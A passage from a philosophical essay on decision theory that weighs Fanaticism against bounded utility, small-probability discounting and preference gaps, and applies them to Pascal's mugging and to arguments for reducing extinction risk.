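In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson replaces general Separability with a version that applies only when the background is probabilistically independent of both options. Russell's contradiction no longer follows, because W, X and Y all depend on the same coin flips. The distant-galaxy argument fails too, since the lives in the galaxy exist exactly when the nearby gamble succeeds. But the argument from uncertainty about Egypt still works. With an independent, heavy-tailed B in the background, the gamble is better by Stochastic Dominance, so by the restricted principle it is also better without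 B, as Fanaticism claims.

To explain why independence should matter, Wilkinson starts from the Sure Thing Principle, on which an option is at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good given every possible answer to some question. When there are infinitely many possible answers, this principle also conflicts with Fanaticism and Stochastic Dominance, so Wilkinson weakens it to the "Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle". The weaker principle applies only if every answer leaves us with the same pair of options, apart from a fixed amount added to all their outcomes. If one option is better in each case, it is better overall. The principle applies to the Indus Valley case, because every discovery leaves the same choice between v and the gamble, but not to Russell's case, where each answer leaves a different finite payoff to compare with the first lottery.

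This restriction is principled, and Wilkinson finds no contradiction in it, though he does not prove that there is none. The difficulty is that, as he acknowledges, the restricted principle and Stochastic Dominance together imply nearly all the verdicts of expected value theory. This is because, for almost any two lotteries with different expected values, some independent background makes the one with the higher expected value stochastically dominant. For instance, an even chance of saving 2,001 lives must be better than saving 1,000 for certain. Minimal Tradeoffs was attractive partly because it allowed caution about risk, but this argument rules out almost all such caution. Anyone who thinks some caution is reasonable therefore has a reason, unrelated to tiny probabilities, to reject the argument.

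### Where this leaves bounded utility

Defenders of bounded utility can keep Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection without restrictions, but Russell shows that they must then accept one of two drawbacks. If utility is a bounded function of the total value of the world, Background Independence fails, as in the Egyptian example. If utility is instead the sum of two bounded functions, one for nearby value and one for distant value, even full Separability holds. But the utility from each region can then get close to its upper limit, and no number of extra happy lives in a distant galaxy could make up for a large enough loss here.

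Russell proves that Background Independence, a reflection principle for finitely many possibilities and a few auxiliary assumptions together imply Fanaticism about good outcomes, bad outcomes or both. For example, let the utility of n happy lives be −2^(−n), which avoids Fanaticism about good outcomes because it rises only towards zero. Adding k lives to every outcome multiplies all expected utilities by 2^(−k), so rankings never change and Background Independence holds. But if negative values of n represent lives of suffering, utility falls without limit as those lives are added. This implies Fanaticism about bad outcomes, where a tiny risk of a terrible enough outcome is worse than any given certain loss.

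Wilkinson's original verdict that "the cure is worse than the disease" therefore looks too strong. The problems with a ceiling appear in finite cases such as the raffle, which gives Fanaticism some advantage. But Fanaticism has problems in infinite cases, and its implications for finite long shots are also hard to believe. Russell adds that infinite cases are not outlandish, since there are infinitely many live possibilities for what our universe is like. He thinks it is premature to be confident in any of the available views.

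### Can infinite expected values be tamed?

Part of the case for a ceiling is that unbounded utility produces infinite expected values, which are hard to compare. On the standard definition, the St Petersburg game and a half chance of playing it both have an expected value of +∞. Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) replaces this single infinity with the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinite numbers of different sizes. On Ord's definition, the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … is an infinite number ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω. Some sums depend on an arbitrary choice in how we construct the hyperreals, and Ord treats comparisons that vary with this choice as indeterminate.

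Ord concludes that a common argument for bounded utility no longer works. This is correct if the argument is that all infinite expected values are the same size, but hyperreal values, which distinguish between infinities, cannot remove Russell's contradictions. Suppose that dominant lotteries always have higher values, and that the values of two lotteries add up when someone plays both. Then W + W has a higher value than X + Y, although they are identical in every case. Hyperreal values must therefore violate one of these conditions, just as real values would. The conflict with Negative Reflection also remains, because an infinite value exceeds every finite payoff, so a fanatic would still exchange any result of a St Petersburg game for another turn.

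### Leaving some lotteries unranked

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that people who find Fanaticism counterintuitive should not adopt the opposite view. Anti-fanatics hold that some sure improvement is always preferable to a small enough shift in probability, whatever is at stake. Suppose the improvement is saving one more life and the shift is 1 in 1,000. There are 1,000 equally likely states of the world, and 1,001 people will survive in each. An anti-fanatic will agree to save one more person in every state in return for losing 1,001 people in the first state, then accept the same trade for the second state, and so on. After 1,000 trades, each state has gained 1,000 survivors and lost 1,001, leaving 1,000 survivors for certain instead of 1,001, which is plainly worse.

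Bounded utility and tail discounting avoid this cycle because they do not satisfy the anti-fanatical principle in every case. They limit how much a tiny chance of a huge payoff can count against a sure outcome, but may still give great weight to a small change in an intermediate probability.

Tarsney therefore favours a middle position on which rational agents may have gaps in their preferences. For some pairs of lotteries, they neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equally good. In everyday life, for example, someone may have no preference between a mountain hike and a theatre show, and may still have none if the hike comes with a free sticker.

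If options can be incomparable in this way, that is another reason to doubt Negative Reflection. Russell compares two lotteries. The first gives the hike and a sticker on heads, and the show on tails. The second gives the show on heads and the hike on tails. The first is better by Stochastic Dominance, because it offers the same chances of the hike and the show, plus a chance of a sticker. Yet it is not better given either heads or tails. Anyone who accepts both this kind of incomparability and Stochastic Dominance must therefore reject Negative Reflection, the principle behind the Indology argument.

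The middle position also implies that Minimal Tradeoffs is not a requirement on all rational agents. For any fixed factor r, there will be some lottery where cutting the probability of the payoff by r is not a definite improvement, however much larger the payoff becomes. But the riskier lottery need not be worse, so nobody has to identify a trade that would be wrong to accept. This still counts as timidity by Beckstead and Thomas's definition, which requires only that the safer lottery be no worse.

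An agent with gaps in their preferences could make a series of trades that ends in a sure loss, so Tarsney suggests that agents treat each choice as forming a new preference and stay consistent with it. This policy would stop the anti-fanatic before the final trade, because saving 1,001 people for certain is better than saving 1,000. It would not protect the dying person from the devil, because the first ticket does not dominate the last. Someone following the policy may stop at any point, but may also accept all 50,000 trades.

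## What follows for Pascal's mugging and for reducing extinction risk?

The devil's tickets have known chances of working. In practice, people have to estimate the probability of a prize, and their estimate may depend on how large the prize is. That dependence is central to Pascal's mugging.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) coined the name in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. He imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Even 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with more than 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger. The post was about an AI that sets its probabilities by Solomonoff induction, which assigns lower probabilities to hypotheses that need longer programs to describe them. Since a short program can describe an enormous number, the lives at stake can grow much faster than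 the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky had no solution, but said he would sooner question his "grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars" to such a mugger.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. The mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so offers to repay Pascal tomorrow with interest if he hands over his wallet. Pascal puts the chance of an honest repayment at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 20,000 livres, 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, but Pascal finds this much less credible than a promise of 100. So the mugger claims magical powers and asks how likely they are to deliver on any promise, however generous. Pascal says 10^-16. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 10^18 extra days. Pascal's utility is proportional to happy days and has no upper limit, so he hands over the wallet, giving up one happy day for an expected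 gain of 100.

### When does Fanaticism require Pascal to pay?

Pascal is safe as long as he finds larger promises less credible. He loses his wallet because he commits to one probability for every promise and then lets the mugger choose the prize. In Fanaticism, too, the probability is fixed before the payoff. If Pascal's confidence never falls below some positive level, however large the promise, Fanaticism implies that some finite promise is worth the wallet. But Fanaticism does not imply that his confidence has such a minimum.

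Let p(x) be the probability that the mugger would deliver x happy days after promising them. Under expected value theory, Pascal should pay only if x × p(x) is greater than 1. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue and have Pascal propose

p(x) = 1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

The expected gain is now less than a millionth of a day for every x. For any given probability, some prize would be large enough to justify handing over the wallet, but promising that prize lowers the probability that the mugger will deliver it. Pascal can therefore accept expected value theory, and with it Fanaticism, and still refuse the mugger.

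In this version, Pascal guesses that the mugger will promise n days with probability 1/2^n. In answer, a boss appears and announces that, whatever n is, 2^n colleagues are each silently promising n days. The number of colleagues cancels the factor 1/2^n, so the expected gain is the sum of n / (10^6 × (n + 1,000)) over all n. The terms approach one millionth instead of zero, so the sum is infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. Pascal gives the story about the colleagues a probability of only 10^-18, but the sum multiplied by 10^-18 is still infinite.

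Pascal could switch to a probability that falls exponentially with the size of the promise, but the mugger objects that Pascal is adjusting the numbers to get the answer he wants. The objection is partly unfair, because if Pascal applies his original function to the total number of days on offer, instead of to each colleague's share, the expected gain is again below a millionth of a day. But expected value theory doesn't guarantee that a reasonable person's confidence will fall this fast, and Yudkowsky's point about short programs is a reason to worry that it won't.

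A ceiling on utility protects Pascal only if it is low enough. If the utility of x happy days is x/(x + 10^20), Bostrom's offer still has about 99 times the expected utility of keeping the wallet. If the probability of delivery were below about 10^-20, no promise would be large enough to outweigh the wallet.

Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, explores another safeguard. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his true expected utilities, and they consider how far this would help him avoid future muggings. Allowing for mistakes gives Pascal a reason to distrust a surprisingly favourable calculation, but the mugger can outweigh that distrust by promising more, unless the distrust grows with the size of the promise.

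### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan's own solution resembles a familiar objection to Pascal's Wager, that for every god who might reward belief there could be another who rewards disbelief. A passer-by asks Pascal to imagine that one of the mugger's colleagues will give him 10^18 happy days for refusing to pay. The mugger has drawn attention to one remote possibility but not to its counterparts. If every remote reward for paying has an equally large and equally probable counterpart for refusing, they cancel out, and Pascal should keep the wallet for its ordinary value. Unlike small-probability discounting, which Hiller and Hasan reject, this solution lets them count the slight harm from the emissions of one car journey, because not driving carries no matching risk.

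This is plausible as a reply to the mugger. They add that someone with power over quadrillions of happy days would have little need for a wallet, so the attempted mugging is evidence against the mugger's claim.

But the cancellation has to be almost perfect. Suppose the chance of bliss is 10^-16 if Pascal pays and 99.9% of that if he refuses. The difference is 10^-19, so if he is promised 10^21 days of bliss, paying still gains him 100 days in expectation. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that an AI would base its decision on any tiny remaining difference. It doesn't help if refusing is slightly more likely to bring the reward, because with enough happy days at stake, Pascal would then have to keep his wallet even if an ordinary robber held a gun to his head.

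The passer-by concedes that if the two sides don't balance, "maybe he should take your offer". The reply therefore addresses the mugging but doesn't refute Fanaticism, because the safe option in Fanaticism's definition has no chance of yielding the larger prize.

### Two bets on extinction risk

Arguments for reducing extinction risk also rely on multiplying small probabilities by vast numbers of lives. They are central to strong longtermism, which *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defends. This is roughly the view that, in the most important decisions people face today, which options are best depends mostly on their effects on the far future.

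Nick Bostrom has supported work on extinction risk with two calculations that use very different figures. In one, lowering the risk by 1 in 10^24 is worth more than saving 100,000 lives, which requires a possible future of more than 10^29 lives. The other assumes only 10^16 future lives, so lowering the risk by 1 in 10^8 saves an expected 10^8 lives, a hundred times as many as an action certain to save a million.

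Neither claim strictly requires Fanaticism, because each concerns only one probability and one prize. But the smaller the probability, the harder the claim is to accept without Fanaticism. Suppose, for example, that utility is u(x) = x/(x + 10^16), where x is the number of lives gained compared with the status quo.

| Chance of preventing extinction | Lives at stake | Sure alternative | Expected utility of the gamble | Utility of the sure alternative |
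|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 10^16 | 1,000,000 lives | 5 × 10^-9 | 10^-10 |
| 10^-24 | any number | 100,000 lives | below 10^-24 | 10^-11 |

An agent with this utility function accepts the 10^-8 bet by a margin of 50 to 1 and refuses the 10^-24 bet no matter how many lives are at stake, so a bounded utility function doesn't necessarily rule out longtermism.

The result depends on how quickly utility approaches its ceiling. If we replace 10^16 in the function with 10^12, saving the million lives has about 100 times the expected utility of the alternative. The two options are about equal at 10^14. If we use 10^30 instead, even the 10^-24 bet becomes worthwhile once slightly more than 10^29 lives are at stake. The earlier difficulty of justifying a benchmark therefore matters in practice.

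The comparison also depends on the baseline. Suppose x counts all future lives, and humanity already has a 90% chance of surviving to produce 10^16 of them. The million lives saved for certain will then usually be added to 10^16 others, where the utility curve is flatter, so the advantage of the 10^-8 bet rises from 50:1 to about 154:1.

For someone who discounts small probabilities, the result depends on which probability they compare with the threshold. Tail discounting ignores improbable outcomes, but survival isn't improbable, so raising its chance from 90% to 90.000001% counts in full. A change of 10^-24 could also count in full if the vast future it protects is probable enough. Another kind of discounter considers the probability that an action will make the difference between survival and extinction. With Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, they would ignore the 10^-24 bet but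 not the 10^-8 bet. With Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, they would ignore both.

Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that discounting small probabilities protects us from cases like Pascal's mugging without undermining longtermism. That seems right if the threshold is about as low as Monton's, or if it applies to outcomes instead of to the difference one action makes.

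### From the total risk to one donor's share

The total risk of extinction may not be small. Greaves and MacAskill cite reviews in which estimates of near-term risk range from around 1% to 50%. Any one project can change that risk by only a much smaller amount. They suggest a probability of at least 1 in 100,000 that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI.

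In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill call fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail, and they think nobody can yet settle the question confidently. They answer the worry partly by pointing out that timidity has serious problems of its own, as Beckstead and Thomas showed. They also argue that the probabilities are not extreme. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seatbelt. The probability that society can affect the far future is well above one in a million.

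The comparison shows that people can sensibly act on such probabilities, but not how much they should give up to do so. A helmet costs very little, whereas $1 billion could save 500,000 people if spent on bednets, at $2,000 per death prevented.

For a single donor, the probabilities are far lower. If $10 billion reduces the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, a proportional estimate for a $10,000 gift is 1 in 100 billion. (The paper gives 1 in 10 billion, an arithmetical slip.) Greaves and MacAskill admit that few everyday decisions rely on probabilities this low. A possible exception is wearing a seatbelt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion. They trust their intuitions about society more than their intuitions about very low probabilities, and tentatively conclude that fanaticism does not undermine their case.

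Under expected utility theory, it makes almost no difference whether society or a single donor is choosing. With 10^16 lives at stake and the utility function used above, the donor's $10,000 gift to reduce extinction risk has an expected utility of 5 × 10^-12. Spending the same money on bednets would save five lives, with a utility of 5 × 10^-16. The gift's expected utility is 10,000 times greater, and the ratio is the same for the whole $10 billion programme because costs and benefits scale in proportion.

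A threshold applied to the difference each action makes works differently. At Monton's threshold, donors should ignore the effect of any gift below 50 cents, but count the same money when it is part of a larger gift. With a somewhat higher threshold, a million donors could each ignore the effect of paying a $10,000 share of a programme that any one of them would support if they were paying for all of it. Drivers who judged every mile separately could likewise decide never to wear a seatbelt, whatever their lifetime risk. These cases give us a good reason to assess repeated or collective actions together, but they don't settle which actions to group.

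### A mugging by the future

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) uses extinction risk to argue against maximising expected utility. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a deadly plague. The stranger adds that the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, and will finish one in time only if it sells one more pint, for £2. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, so the combined probability is 10^-15. With 10^16 future lives at stake, buying the stranger a pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out later anyway, but the expected benefit is still a tenth of a life, and he buys the pint.

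The ceiling that left room for longtermism does not protect Pascal here. Before his objection, the pint has an expected utility of 5 × 10^-16, as much as saving five people for certain. But on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, spending even $2 on reducing extinction risk lowers it by 2 × 10^-15, which has twice the expected utility of the pint. Pascal therefore refuses the stranger, but extinction risk still determines how he spends his £2.

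This worries Balfour, whose stranger argues that Pascal now faces a mugging every waking moment, because any choice might affect the future of humanity. For example, driving to one grocery shop slightly raises the chance of a collision with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies with an equally far-fetched reason to go there, which is that the shop's calm blue branding might prevent some future leader from making a rash decision. The stranger answers that having a story on each side doesn't make the two equally probable, and that the smallest difference in probability is enough to determine which shop Pascal should choose.

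Greaves and MacAskill think that the unpredictable effects of trivial choices plausibly cancel out in expectation. They don't think the same of work on AI safety, because they consider it too pessimistic to insist that such work is no more likely to succeed than to make things worse. Hiller and Hasan think at least some of Balfour's risks also cancel out, but acknowledge that their defence works only for those that do.

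Balfour is right that ignorance of the difference does not prove that the probabilities are equal. But searching for tiny differences between grocery shops takes time that Pascal could spend on better-understood ways of reducing risk, so in practice maximising expected utility may not require the constant vigilance that the stranger demands. The theoretical problem remains, because if Pascal did have slight evidence in favour of one shop, and enough lives were at stake, that evidence would outweigh every ordinary reason for choosing the other.

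### How much evidence does a probability need?

The probabilities in longtermist arguments are open to dispute. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, responds to the argument that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, no matter how many credible models imply low stakes. Thorstad objects that strong and initially implausible claims need substantial evidence before anyone gives them a non-trivial probability. One such claim, the time of perils hypothesis, is that extinction risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries.

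The value of reducing extinction risk depends heavily on this hypothesis. A future of 10^16 lives could consist of a billion people per century for ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction stays at 1% per century, humanity can expect to last only about 100 centuries, with 10^11 lives. Lowering the present risk by 1 in 10^8 then saves only 1,000 lives in expectation, and saving a million for certain is far better. If there is instead a 1% chance that the risk soon falls almost to zero and all 10^16 lives come about, the expected number of lives rises to about 10^14, and the two options are roughly equal. With the utility function from the earlier example, the sure option is still better by about 2 to 1.

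The case for reducing extinction risk can therefore depend on whether 1% is too high or too low. Greaves and MacAskill give a similar example, in which bednets would do more good than reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe if the expected number of future people were 10^14, the risk were 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk. They consider these figures unreasonable in combination but acknowledge that this is contentious. Thorstad is right that such judgements need evidence, but a defender of longtermism can reply that it is also a strong claim that the time of perils hypothesis has negligible probability.

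This dispute is largely separate from Fanaticism, because 1% is not a tiny probability. Someone can find the evidence for longtermism strong enough or too weak whether or not they accept Fanaticism. But Fanaticism makes scepticism less decisive. If the probability turns out to be one in a billion instead of 1%, a large enough possible future could still make up for the difference.

### Uncertainty about Fanaticism itself

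Someone unsure whether Fanaticism is true might hope to give it only a little weight. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this is impossible for an agent who treats moral uncertainty in the way expected utility theory treats ordinary uncertainty. Suppose the agent has confidence c in a theory with an unbounded utility function A, and confidence 1 − c in a theory with a bounded function B. The agent then maximises the expectation of

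U(x) = c × A(x) + (1 − c) × B(x).

If c is above zero, U has no ceiling, however small c is, so the agent is reckless.

For example, let B(x) be x/(x + 10^16) and A(x) be x/10^16, so that the two theories nearly agree about small numbers of lives. An agent certain of B would never choose a 10^-24 chance of preventing extinction over saving 100,000 lives. An agent with 1% confidence in A would choose it if more than 10^31 lives were at stake, which is only a hundred times as many as expected value theory requires. Discounting improbable moral theories would not change this agent's choice, since 1% is well above any of the thresholds discussed here.

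The argument assumes that we can measure the utilities of different moral theories on a common scale. In *Expected choiceworthiness and fanaticism* (2024), Calvin Baker argues that rescaling the theories by a statistical measure, such as the variance of their values, could not prevent one of them from dominating the rest. Baker also doubts that solutions borrowed from ordinary decision theory would work. He treats this dominance as a reason to doubt that we should handle moral uncertainty by maximising an expectation, since some rival methods are not fanatical.

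This is a reasonable response for someone who is more confident that Fanaticism is false than that expected utility theory applies to moral uncertainty. But the alternatives have problems too. The simplest is to act on whichever theory seems most probable. An agent with 51% confidence in one theory and 49% in another would then make a choice for a trivial gain by the first theory's standards, even if it was catastrophic by the second's.
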